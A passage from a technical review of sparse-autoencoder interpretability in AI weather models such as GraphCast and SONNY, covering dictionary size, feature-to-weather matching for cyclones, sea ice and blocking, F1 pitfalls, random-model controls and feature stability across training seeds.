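Every doubling of k thus reduces the error by the same proportion. If each doubling removed 20 per cent of the remaining error, going from 16 to 256 would remove 59 per cent. The curve has no bend beyond which extra features stop helping, so reconstruction error alone cannot show how many features a node "really" has. Because 512 independent directions can rebuild any 512-channel vector exactly, a good reconstruction with a large k is also poor evidence that the state has a sparse structure. A small k gives a stronger test of that structure and a shorter explanation of each node, but leaves more of the state unexplained.

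Small k also makes training harder. On average, a feature is active at a fraction k/n of the nodes, where n is the dictionary size. With k = 256 and n = 2,048, that is one node in eight, or 1,024 vectors per batch. With k = 16 and n = 16,384, it is one in 1,024, or eight vectors per batch. Dead features accordingly took much longer to revive in the sparser SAEs, especially those with large dictionaries, and some runs never revived 90 per cent of them. Among the runs that did, the amount of data needed also followed an approximate power law.

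For the sparser SAEs, a larger dictionary did not measurably change the error. MacMillan and Ouellette note that dead features may explain this, since a dictionary of 16,384 entries is effectively small if most of them are unused. They suggest that a different β or number of revived features might help.

A larger dictionary can also make individual features harder to find. For cyclones, the best single features came from the dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect feature splitting, in which a bigger dictionary divides one general feature into several special ones, such as separate features for Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons. Suppose one feature is active at every cyclone and nowhere else, so that its F1 score is 1. If it splits into four features that each cover a quarter of the cyclones, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, and its F1 score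 drops to

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

The dictionary has lost no information about cyclones, but its best single feature for them scores much worse. For atmospheric rivers (long bands of intense moisture transport), the scores showed no clear trend with dictionary size. A sensible size so depends on how broad a category the researcher is looking for, and choosing it by its score on storm labels makes an otherwise label-free method depend on labels.

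MacMillan and Ouellette compare the SAE with SINDy, an older sparse method used in fluid dynamics. SINDy writes a system's rate of change as a sum of a few functions, such as x² or cos(x), from a list that the researcher draws up in advance. Its terms are therefore readable from the start, whereas an SAE learns its directions from the data and the researcher has to work out afterwards what each one means. Training the SAE again with a different random seed can also give a different set of directions.

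### KAN-SAE

Cheon proposed a different kind of encoder in May 2026. A common SAE without TopK passes each feature's score h through a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Cheon argues that this is too rigid for the atmosphere, where a pattern may appear only past some threshold or stop growing once it has fully developed. The KAN-SAE therefore learns a separate curve φ for every feature:

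α = φ(h), with φ(t) = c₁B₁(t) + … + c₉B₉(t)

The curve is a B-spline. Each B is a short, smooth bump, and the nine control points c set the curve's height along its range. The name KAN comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which use learned curves like these throughout. The decoder is the usual weighted sum of directions.

Cheon trained a KAN-SAE and a ReLU baseline on the last transformer block of SONNY, each with 1,024 features for 384 channels and the same L1 penalty. The results are from held-out days, except for the correlations between features, which use each feature's average over Europe for 500 days.

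| | KAN-SAE | ReLU baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Features alive | 95.2% | 55.5% |
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Mean sum of activations (L1 norm) | 111.4 | 147.4 |
| Median correlation between features | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Feature pairs correlated above 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |

The KAN-SAE thus kept far more of its dictionary in use, with less duplication, and reconstructed the state slightly less well.

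Cheon then looked for features with spatially concentrated activity, without using weather labels. Feature 590 was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave, and peaked 2° from the heatwave's centre. The best match in the ReLU baseline peaked 51° away, over the Middle East. Feature 831 was most active over the western Pacific on 14 September 2018, when Typhoon Mangkhut was at Category 5. Both SAEs had a feature that peaked within 3° of the typhoon, but the KAN-SAE's activity was more concentrated.

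To test whether feature 590 affects the forecast, Cheon multiplied its decoder direction by a factor between 0 and 2, added the result to SONNY's latent state on each day from 25 to 29 June 2019, and ran the rest of the model. At a factor of 2, the 24-hour forecast of 2 m temperature rose by 1.42 K on average over Europe and by more than 3 K in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the factor (r² above 0.99). z500 also changed, and sea-level pressure fell, which is consistent with a heat low.

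### Is the nonlinear encoder essential?

The experiments don't establish Cheon's conclusion that "nonlinear activations are essential" for interpreting these models, mainly because the baseline combines ReLU with an L1 penalty and has no way of reviving dead features. MacMillan and Ouellette had abandoned a similar design in their work on GraphCast. A TopK SAE with an auxiliary loss would have been the natural comparison.

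Cheon's later work suggests that these remedies are enough to keep the features alive. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) trained another KAN-SAE in November, on an ensemble model that succeeds SONNY. Its encoder uses ReLU and TopK, with 32 of 2,048 features active, and an auxiliary loss. The learned curves are now in the decoder, where they rescale each activation before the weighted sum. None of the features is dead, so a spline encoder is clearly not necessary to keep the whole dictionary in use. Cheon didn't test a version without the curves, so it's unknown whether they still help.

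The 95.2 per cent also depends on a definition of "alive" that differs from the baseline's. Cheon counts a KAN-SAE feature as alive if the largest of its nine control points is at least 1.4021 in size, a threshold that separates two clusters in the data. A baseline feature counts as alive if it is ever active. A large control point shows that training has shaped the curve, but not that the feature is selective. Cheon acknowledges that the threshold needs a firmer basis.

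Half of the KAN-SAE's features were active on at least 51 of 53 test days, while the baseline's median was a single day. Cheon treats this as a success, but it could equally mean that many KAN-SAE features are not sparse. Each day has 7,200 patches, so a sparse feature could still be active somewhere on the globe every day. Checking sparsity requires counting how many features are active at each patch. The L1 norm cannot replace that count, because a less sparse code can have a lower norm. For example, five activations of 1 have an L1 norm of 5, while one activation of 10 has an L1 norm of 10. A spline can also give small nonzero values almost everywhere, whereas ReLU gives exact zeros for negative inputs.

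The heatwave result is the best argument for the new encoder, but it probably shows that SONNY's latent state contains a linear direction that locates the event, which the baseline failed to learn. According to Cheon, the curve φ for feature 590 stays near zero in ordinary weather and then rises steeply. If φ(h) always increases with h, the patch with the largest φ(h) also has the largest h, which is just a weighted sum of the channels. Removing the curve would then leave the peak in the same place, 2° from the heatwave. The baseline may have missed this direction because so many of its features were dead. ReLU can also express a threshold, through a negative constant in the encoder, but it cannot express a bend or a plateau above that threshold.

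Both SAEs found the typhoon, so the evidence that a nonlinear encoder is needed comes from a single heatwave in one layer of one model. The title *Beyond Linear Superposition* is somewhat misleading, because the KAN-SAE still rebuilds the latent state as a linear sum of directions.

Steering doesn't test the encoder, because it uses only the decoder direction. According to the abstract, steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but the experiments in the paper steer only the heatwave feature, and only by increasing it. The direction is also added after the last transformer block, where little follows except the step that converts the state into a forecast. The experiments show that the direction corresponds to warmth over Europe in SONNY's output. A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how unusual that is.

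Cheon also describes a "circuit" leading to feature 590, based on two first-layer features whose activity correlates with that of feature 590 at 0.90 and −0.897 over 500 days. The seasons alone could produce both correlations, since European heat and most things related to sunlight rise and fall together over the year. Switching off one of the first-layer features and measuring feature 590 would test the circuit directly.

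The later dictionary also shows that explained variance is hard to interpret without knowing how the channels were scaled. In the ensemble model, one of the 768 channels carries 59 per cent of the variance and five carry 95 per cent, so an SAE that rebuilt only those five would score 95 per cent. Cheon therefore gave every channel the same variance before training, and the SAE explained 64 per cent on held-out vectors. The May paper describes no such step for SONNY, so its 84.2 per cent may have been easier to achieve.

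Cheon used the new dictionary to study where the ensemble's uncertainty comes from. The ensemble generates different forecasts using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. After one step, the resulting variance in the features was 3.8 times larger within 20° of the equator than poleward of 45°. The spread in z500 then grew most in the mid-latitude storm tracks, increasing by a factor of 4.2 in three days near 50° N, compared with 1.5 at the equator. The map of this growth had a correlation of 0.91 with the Eady growth rate, a standard estimate of how fast mid-latitude storms can develop.

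This result is interesting, but most of it doesn't depend on the dictionary. The growth of the spread comes from the forecasts themselves, and one could sum the early variance over raw channels instead of features. Cheon used individual features in one test, which predicted where the z500 spread on day 3 would depart from its usual pattern. On unseen dates, the early spread and the Eady rate together gave an R² of 0.016, and adding 100 features raised it to 0.046. The gain is real but small, and 100 raw channels might have done as well.

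### Neurons or a dictionary

These choices would be unnecessary if the network's own units were interpretable. The argument that they are not goes back to work on language models. Anthropic (2023) introduced its dictionary method by arguing that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons, so a dictionary is needed to separate them.

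Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata argues that the classic examples from image models came from flaws in the architecture and weak tools, and that neurons with several uses mostly started with one and expanded into related ones. In an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

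Other studies have taken measurements and reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire co-authored by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a related Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

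Two results are less favourable to neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed per word or word fragment rose about twentyfold, so an explanation in terms of neurons can get longer as models grow. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

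None of these studies concerns weather models, and their neurons are hidden units, the intermediate numbers inside the small networks that compute each update. Each hidden unit passes through a nonlinear function and then adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. MacMillan and Ouellette's neurons are instead the 512 channels of the residual stream itself. The argument that rotating the axes would leave the forecast unchanged applies to those channels but not to hidden units, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately.

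The poor F1 scores of single channels for cyclones therefore don't count against reading neurons in Cammarata's sense. GraphCast's node and edge networks have hidden units in every layer, and the same cyclone probe could run on them without training a dictionary, choosing k or dealing with dead features. Since GraphCast is far smaller than the language models in these studies, its units may well be less selective. Cammarata would expect them to cover broader categories, perhaps all rotating storms rather than just tropical cyclones. Results from the smallest models in inneratom-ai's sample suggest that a small network also needs a larger share of its units at any one time, though even these models have 270 million parameters, seven times as many as GraphCast.

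A dictionary would be useful even if individual hidden units were interpretable. A hidden unit shows one contribution by one layer, whereas the latent state at layer 8 contains the encoder's output plus everything the first eight layers have added. If GraphCast builds its representation of a cyclone from many small contributions, a direction in the latent state can identify the storm even though no single unit does so well. Comparing the best hidden unit in the first eight layers with the best dictionary feature at layer 8, on the same storms, would show whether GraphCast does this.

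## Matching dictionary features to weather and testing the labels

Each feature in a trained dictionary has a number and a direction but no name. To find out what feature 3243 of the GraphCast dictionary responds to, a researcher runs the sparse autoencoder on the saved states to get the feature's activation at every mesh node and time. These activations form a series of global maps, and the researcher names the feature by finding something in the weather that the maps resemble.

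Matching features to concepts is easier with language models, because the text that activates a feature consists of words for concepts. Fluid dynamics has no comparable vocabulary. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that researchers disagree about what makes part of a flow a coherent structure. Some require the fluid inside it to travel together, some look for patterns that describe the flow compactly, and others look for patterns that are easy to predict. A standing wave behind a mountain range doesn't meet the first criterion, because air blows through it, but it meets the third, because the wave stays in place. A feature that matches no named phenomenon may therefore still correspond to a real structure in the flow.

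### Activation maps and regular cycles

Some features vary with the time of day or the season, and a power spectrum can identify them. MacMillan and Ouellette averaged each feature's activation over the globe at every time step and measured how much of its variation occurs at each period. The spectrum, averaged over all features, has peaks at half a day, a day, half a year and a year. They attribute the half-day and half-year peaks to geography, since a daytime feature may be active over one side of the planet and then the other, and a winter feature may be active in the northern winter and then in the southern one.

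The method can miss or misidentify cycles. If a feature were equally active wherever the sun was rising, its global average would stay constant and the spectrum would show no daily cycle. Six-hourly data cannot resolve periods shorter than 12 hours, so an eight-hour cycle would appear as a daily one.

MacMillan and Ouellette sorted the features by spectrum and named them from maps, as with the heatwave and typhoon features that Cheon found in SONNY. Among the strongly daily features, number 342 is active over arid land in the early morning and 3103 over the oceans. Feature 3614 follows the tropical rain belt, 2359 follows especially dry areas of ocean, and 356 follows the rain forests. Feature 655, which has a yearly cycle, follows the seasonal shift in desert heating. They also found daily features that were harder to interpret.

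### Sea ice in a model without ice data

Two of the yearly features resemble sea ice. When MacMillan and Ouellette overlaid ice extents from the National Snow and Ice Data Center, feature 1710 followed the Arctic ice through the year and feature 1437 followed the Antarctic ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so they suggest that the model infers it. They note that their evidence is only a correlation.

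The season alone could produce much of this match. GraphCast receives the time of year as a sine and a cosine. If t is the time of year as an angle, then

a cos t + b sin t = r cos(t − φ)

so a weighted sum of the two inputs can peak in any month, including March, when Arctic ice is most extensive. GraphCast also receives latitude and longitude. Together, these inputs are enough for a feature that spreads and shrinks over the Arctic Ocean every year without any information about that year's ice.

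Temperature could account for the differences between years. Sea water freezes at about −1.8 °C, and in winter the air over thick ice is far colder than the air over open water. ERA5 contains this contrast because ECMWF used observed ice cover as an input to its physical model. A feature that is active over the sea wherever the 2 m temperature is well below freezing would closely follow the winter ice edge.

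Both explanations can be tested. Arctic ice shrank to a record low in September 2012, and a feature that follows only the calendar would not show this drop. A more general test would subtract the average seasonal cycle from both the feature and the ice, then correlate what remains. To separate ice from temperature, one could compare icy and ice-free nodes at the same temperature, ideally in late summer, when the air over both melting ice and nearby water is close to 0 °C. The paper reports neither comparison. The maps support the label "follows the ice edge", but they don't show that GraphCast derives any information about ice that its temperature input doesn't already contain.

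### Cyclones, rivers and blocking

For extreme weather, MacMillan and Ouellette could test features against hand-drawn labels. Kim, Graubner and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale dataset for training deep learning segmentation and tracking*, describe how trained annotators outlined tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking events (large highs that stay in place for days) on maps of ERA5 data. The cyclone and river masks cover 9,850 hours, picked at random from 1980 to 2022, with two annotators for each.

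MacMillan and Ouellette used the masks from 2019 to 2021 that coincide with GraphCast's six-hourly steps. At the average sampling rate, about 690 labelled hours fall in those three years and one in six falls on a six-hourly step, so the test probably used about 115 snapshots. For each feature, they fitted a logistic probe that uses the feature's activation at a node to estimate the probability p that a cyclone covers that node. Because cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, the training loss gives cyclone nodes and cyclone-free nodes equal total weight.

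Feature 3243, the cyclone detector with an F1 of 0.48, tracked Hurricane Ida to landfall in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis across the Pacific in 2019. The best single neuron (channel) scored 0.01, and MacMillan and Ouellette call it "essentially a randomized predictor".

For atmospheric rivers, the best neuron reached 0.30. It beat only one of the dictionaries but was not far behind the best. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because rivers correlate strongly with water vapour. The labels may add to the effect, because the annotators drew the rivers on maps of water vapour and vapour transport, so any channel that tracks moisture will match the masks to some degree. Feature 1820 appears to be more specific. In February 2019, during a "Pineapple Express" that brought moist air to the western United States, it followed the transport of vapour,

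IVT = (1/g) |∫ q **v** dp|

where q is specific humidity, **v** the horizontal wind, p pressure and g gravity. It did not simply mark all moist air. GraphCast receives both q and **v**, so it would only have to combine them. Feature 1820 had the second-highest F1 in its dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette chose to show it because the top one, 1006, was active at far fewer nodes.

No feature in any dictionary matched blocking well, and the best F1 was 0.1. A poor match would be likely even if GraphCast represents blocking in some form. Meteorologists have no universally accepted definition of blocking, and most definitions require the blocking high to persist for days, whereas GraphCast receives two states six hours apart. Kim and colleagues also discarded blocking masks smaller than 2 million km², so every block covers at least 160 mesh nodes, while each activation describes a single node.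 A probe that uses all 512 channels, or a group of neighbouring nodes, would be a fairer test of whether GraphCast represents blocking.

### How far the masks can be trusted

The two annotators often disagreed, which makes a perfect score impossible. Kim and colleagues measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both annotators marked divided by the area that at least one of them marked. For a single pair of masks,

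F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

The mean IoU was 0.22 for cyclones, 0.42 for atmospheric rivers and 0.35 for blocking. These correspond roughly to F1 scores of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.52. Experts in an earlier project agreed about as poorly, with an IoU of 0.26 for cyclones and 0.34 for atmospheric rivers.

Feature 3243 thus matches the cyclone masks at least as well as one annotator matches another. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the IoU is averaged over many maps, and those on which only one annotator saw a cyclone lower the average. Still, 0.48 is much better than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

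Transferring the masks to the mesh probably lowers the score further. Each mesh node takes input from grid points within about 80 km, and MacMillan and Ouellette counted a node as a cyclone only if the mask covered all of those points, so nodes near the edge of a storm became negatives. Suppose a round mask covers 200,000 km², which gives it a radius of 252 km. Only nodes within 172 km of the centre, an area 47 per cent as large as the mask, would count as positive. A feature active over exactly the area the annotator drew would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.47, for an F1 of 0.64.

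In an independent check, Liu and colleagues trained their own layer-8 dictionary and compared it with footprints based on official storm tracks and measured wind radii. The leading feature had a median F1 of 0.51.

### What F1 does with rare events

In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Correct negatives don't appear in the formula, so the score depends heavily on how rare the event is. Take a detector that finds 99 per cent of cyclone nodes and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of the others. For one cyclone node and 10,000 others, TP = 0.99, FP = 100 and FN = 0.01, so

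F1 = 1.98 / (1.98 + 100 + 0.01) ≈ 0.02

Most people would call this a good detector. The table compares it with three others, for cyclones and for a hypothetical event that covers 5 per cent of nodes.

| Detector | F1, cyclones | F1, event at 5% of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% recall, 1% false alarms | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 50% recall, 1% false alarms | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 50% recall, 0.005% false alarms | 0.50 | 0.67 |
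| Always "yes" | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

The neuron's score of 0.01 is therefore about 50 times that of an uninformative detector, so it is wrong to call it a randomised predictor. It could have 50 per cent recall and 1 per cent false alarms, or 90 per cent recall and 1.8 per cent false alarms. But the blocking score of 0.1 could be close to worthless. Kim and colleagues find blocking 5 to 10 per cent of the time in bands near 50° latitude. If blocking covered 5 per cent of the whole globe, always answering "yes" would score as well as the best feature.

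The fairness of the comparison between neuron and feature depends on the threshold, the value of p above which the probe reports a cyclone. The paper does not state the threshold, but the usual choice is 0.5. The balanced loss trains the probe as if half of all nodes lay under cyclones, so a threshold of 0.5 gives far too many false alarms in the real atmosphere, where cyclones are much rarer.

That lowers the scores of neurons much more than those of dictionary features. A dictionary feature is exactly zero at most nodes, because only 32 of 4,096 are active at any node, and this keeps false alarms low at any threshold above zero. A neuron has some value at every node. Suppose a neuron's values at cyclone-free nodes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its values at cyclone nodes have the same distribution centred 4 units higher. The balanced probe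 reaches p = 0.5 halfway between the two means, at 2. At that threshold, recall is 98 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 2.3 per cent and the F1 is 0.009. If the threshold rises to 4.1, recall drops to 46 per cent, but false alarms almost vanish and the F1 rises to 0.55. Depending on the threshold, the same neuron would thus score below the published 0.01 or above feature 3243's 0.48.

GraphCast may well have no such neuron, but the published score cannot rule one out if the threshold was 0.5. MacMillan and Ouellette also show that the three-year average map of neuron 19, an informative neuron, looks nothing like the map of cyclones. This adds little evidence, because even where cyclones are present 1 per cent of the time, a shift of 4 standard deviations during cyclones would change the neuron's average by only 0.04 standard deviations.

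Choosing every threshold to maximise F1 on some years and scoring on others would resolve this. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) uses the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It needs no threshold and does not depend on how rare the positives are. The imaginary neuron has an AUROC of 0.998. For cyclones, the AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it hardly changes between a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and one of 0.005 per cent, although that difference determines whether a map of detections is usable.

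The F1 of feature 3243 is valid regardless of the neuron's true score. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar value without fitting a threshold, by counting any activation above zero as a detection. It remains unclear how much of an advantage the dictionary has over the raw channels.

### Random weather models and random dictionaries

A feature can match the weather because GraphCast has learned something or because the pattern was already in its inputs. To tell these apart, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another SAE on the states of a GraphCast with random weights. The features of this SAE also had daily and seasonal peaks in their spectra. Sunlight, the hour and the date are all inputs, so even a random function of them will repeat every day and every year. Such peaks are therefore not evidence of learning.

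The maps differed more. Among the 20 most active features of each SAE, those from the trained model looked like weather patterns, while those from the random model mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. This comparison was made by eye, and the paper includes no cyclone scores or ice maps for the random model. Those would be useful because a very deep low gives a node unusual inputs, which a random network might well turn into an unusual latent vector.

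Work on language models gives reason for caution. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Another language model described each feature and then tried to predict from the description where the feature was active. In many settings these predictions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. But the features in random models stayed tied to one or a few word fragments at every depth, while those in trained models became more general in later layers. The fixed regions in the random GraphCast may be equivalent to the word-fragment features in random language models.

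Heap and colleagues also found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights from before training did. A strict test of GraphCast would compare the trained model with versions using each kind of random weights.

A separate control leaves the weather model unchanged and randomises the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this for two language models by holding parts of the SAE at or near random values and training the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at editing a language model's knowledge through the features.

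Many of the closest matches came from baseline SAEs that were only partly random. Their directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any useful direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the directions were fully frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict on SAEs.

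Chance matches are less likely in GraphCast's dictionary, which has 4,096 features, than in the language-model dictionaries, which had at least 73,728. In the earlier example, a cyclone shifts a 512-channel vector by 20 units, against a background standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best of 4,096 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.155 with that shift, so it would pick up about 3 of the 20 units and, with an ideal threshold, reach an F1 of about 0.25. Feature 3243 scores clearly higher, but this rough estimate suggests that a random dictionary would score above zero. Nobody seems to have tried one on GraphCast.

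Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, some up to 20,000 times as common as others. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although they explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK, the design used for GraphCast, did better, recovering 43 per cent. All four found mainly the common directions. Cyclones, which occur at one node in 10,000, would be in the rarer half of that frequency range, so many equally rare weather patterns could be missing from the dictionary.

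Benson and colleagues provide the evidence closest to weather. They decomposed vectors that summarise satellite images of the land surface. Features from an SAE with a frozen random dictionary were about as selective for land-cover types as those from trained SAEs, and varied over similar distances. Sparsity alone can therefore produce a tidy map of a feature in spatial data. The trained SAEs did reconstruct the vectors better, leaving one-eighth as much variance unexplained.

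### Sliding the map to test a label

Gu and Last labelled features of the same GraphCast dictionary with physical variables instead of event masks. For a feature f and an ERA5 variable m, they computed

A(f, m) = average of (m − mean of m) / (standard deviation of m)

where the outer average covers only the nodes and times at which f is active. The candidate label is the variable with the largest A, positive or negative. The labels in their experiments come from four variables: vorticity at 850 hPa, humidity at 600 hPa, ascent in the middle troposphere, and wind shear between low and high levels.

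Weather varies smoothly, so neighbouring nodes tend to have similar values. A feature that is active over 100 adjacent nodes therefore provides closer to one independent measurement than 100, and an ordinary significance test would be far too lenient. Gu and Last instead compared the true alignment with 127 others, made by rotating the feature's map by different amounts of longitude relative to the weather. Rotation preserves the size, shape and latitude of the active area. A feature that is active throughout the tropics will coincide with moist air after any rotation, so that overlap alone doesn't justify labelling it "humidity".

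If the true alignment gives a stronger association than all 127 rotations, its p-value is 1/128, or about 0.008. Gu and Last then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, here to 5 per cent. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k of them, where k is the largest number that satisfies

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / n

They also required the best variable to lead the second-best by a wider margin than in 95 per cent of the rotations. On artificial data with no real alignment, the whole procedure still labelled 2.7 per cent of features.

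The paper does not specify which tests the correction covers, and this affects how far to trust a single label. If it covers all 4,096 features, with one test each, at least 640 of them would need the minimum p-value of 1/128 before any could pass. If it instead covers the four variables of one feature at a time, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and 1/128 is about 0.008. About 4/128, or 3 per cent, of features would then pass by chance, close to the reported 2.7 per cent. The second reading seems more likely, in which case the procedure doesn't correct for the number of features.

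In a dictionary of 4,096 features, a rate of 2.7 per cent would give about 110 labels by chance. Roughly one label in nine could then be wrong if the test labelled 1,000 features in all, and more than half could be wrong if it labelled only 200.

Gu and Last stress that their labels are statistical associations and don't establish that a feature represents the variable. Fixed geography, for example, could make a label misleading. A feature that is always active over the Amazon would coincide with humid air at its true position and with drier air after most rotations, so it could be labeled a humidity feature when it only marks a place. Comparing the feature's map with the weather on the same date in other years would reveal this, because a feature tied to a place would match those years equally well.

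## Repeating the decomposition with new seeds and at other layers

The cyclone detector that MacMillan and Ouellette found in GraphCast (feature 3243, with an F1 of 0.48) comes from a single SAE training run. An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If another seed produces a dictionary without such a feature, the feature may depend as much on the starting weights as on GraphCast. Until October 2026, published SAE studies of GraphCast used one run per layer. Liu and colleagues then trained five dictionaries at each of the 16 layers.

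### Why two runs can disagree

A feature's number identifies it only within its own dictionary, because reordering the features leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, feature 1710 tracks Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary but is the second-best match for tropical cyclones in Liu and colleagues' main dictionary for the same layer.

Researchers therefore compare dictionaries by the directions of their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features from two runs so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Two runs on the same data in the same order shared only 42 per cent of their features in the language model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent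 in the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one run, and many of these had a clear interpretation.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many separate minima. Each run ends in one of them, and different dictionaries can reconstruct the same latent states about equally well.

Two dictionaries can divide the same information into different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes, but storms work as well. Suppose storms occur in three ocean basins and at three strengths. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each basin and one for each strength, with two active for every storm. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The second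 is sparser, so training tends to favour it when the dictionary has room for the extra features, although it contains no new information. Leask and colleagues found such merged features in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke up a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. They compared dictionaries of different sizes, but two runs of the same size could also differ in which concepts they split or merge.

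Two dictionaries can also describe the same part of the latent space with different directions. Suppose GraphCast represents the time of year as a position on a circle in some plane. Since an SAE's activations are never negative, it needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One run might place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. No direction from the first run has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any from the second, so a matching test would find no matches. But both sets describe the same plane, and the direction at 60° is exactly the sum of those at 0° and 120°.

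Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs. The features that rarely reappeared still lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace each time. In artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 confined to a plane, the ordinary directions almost always reappeared, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. Longer training did not eliminate unstable features in GPT-2; their share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

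Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a standard requirement and that TopK SAEs can largely meet it. They reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on language-model data. That average could still include many weak matches, for example if 60 per cent of features matched perfectly and 40 per cent had a similarity of 0.5.

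Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. It requires every vector to be an exact sum of k directions, with no two sets of activations giving the same vector. GraphCast's dictionaries reconstruct the vectors with some error, so they don't meet the first condition. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only for a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For k = 32 and n = 4,096, that is more than 10¹⁶⁰ vectors, compared with 2.4 billion in 40 years of GraphCast states. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish this.

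Language-model results give mixed evidence about how stable GraphCast's features would be across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied a small model with 512 channels, the same number as GraphCast. Across three seeds, 64 per cent of features were stable with k = 64, 56 per cent with k = 128 and 3 per cent with k = 256, so the k of 32 used for GraphCast probably favours stability. But cyclone features may be less stable because cyclones are rare. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features were active at 0.18 per cent of positions on average and the stable ones at 0.44 per cent, while cyclones cover about 0.01 per cent of GraphCast's nodes.

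### Measuring position, pressure and intensity

Liu and colleagues compared their features with 205 tropical cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The data included 2,115 six-hourly time steps with at least one cyclone, and 4,118 records of a single storm at a single time. A storm's footprint is the area inside its 34-knot (63 km/h) wind radius. For pressure, they used the ERA5 sea-level pressure minus its normal value for the place, date and hour.

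They scored every feature on three attributes:

- Position: the F1 between the nodes where the feature is active and the footprints of all cyclones at that time.
- Pressure structure: the rank correlation between the feature's activation and the depth of the low, node by node, within 12° of the storm's centre. It is high if the feature is most active where the pressure is lowest.
- Intensity: the difference D between the feature's strongest activation in the footprint and the storm's deepest pressure anomaly, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 over all records. A value near 0 is a good match.

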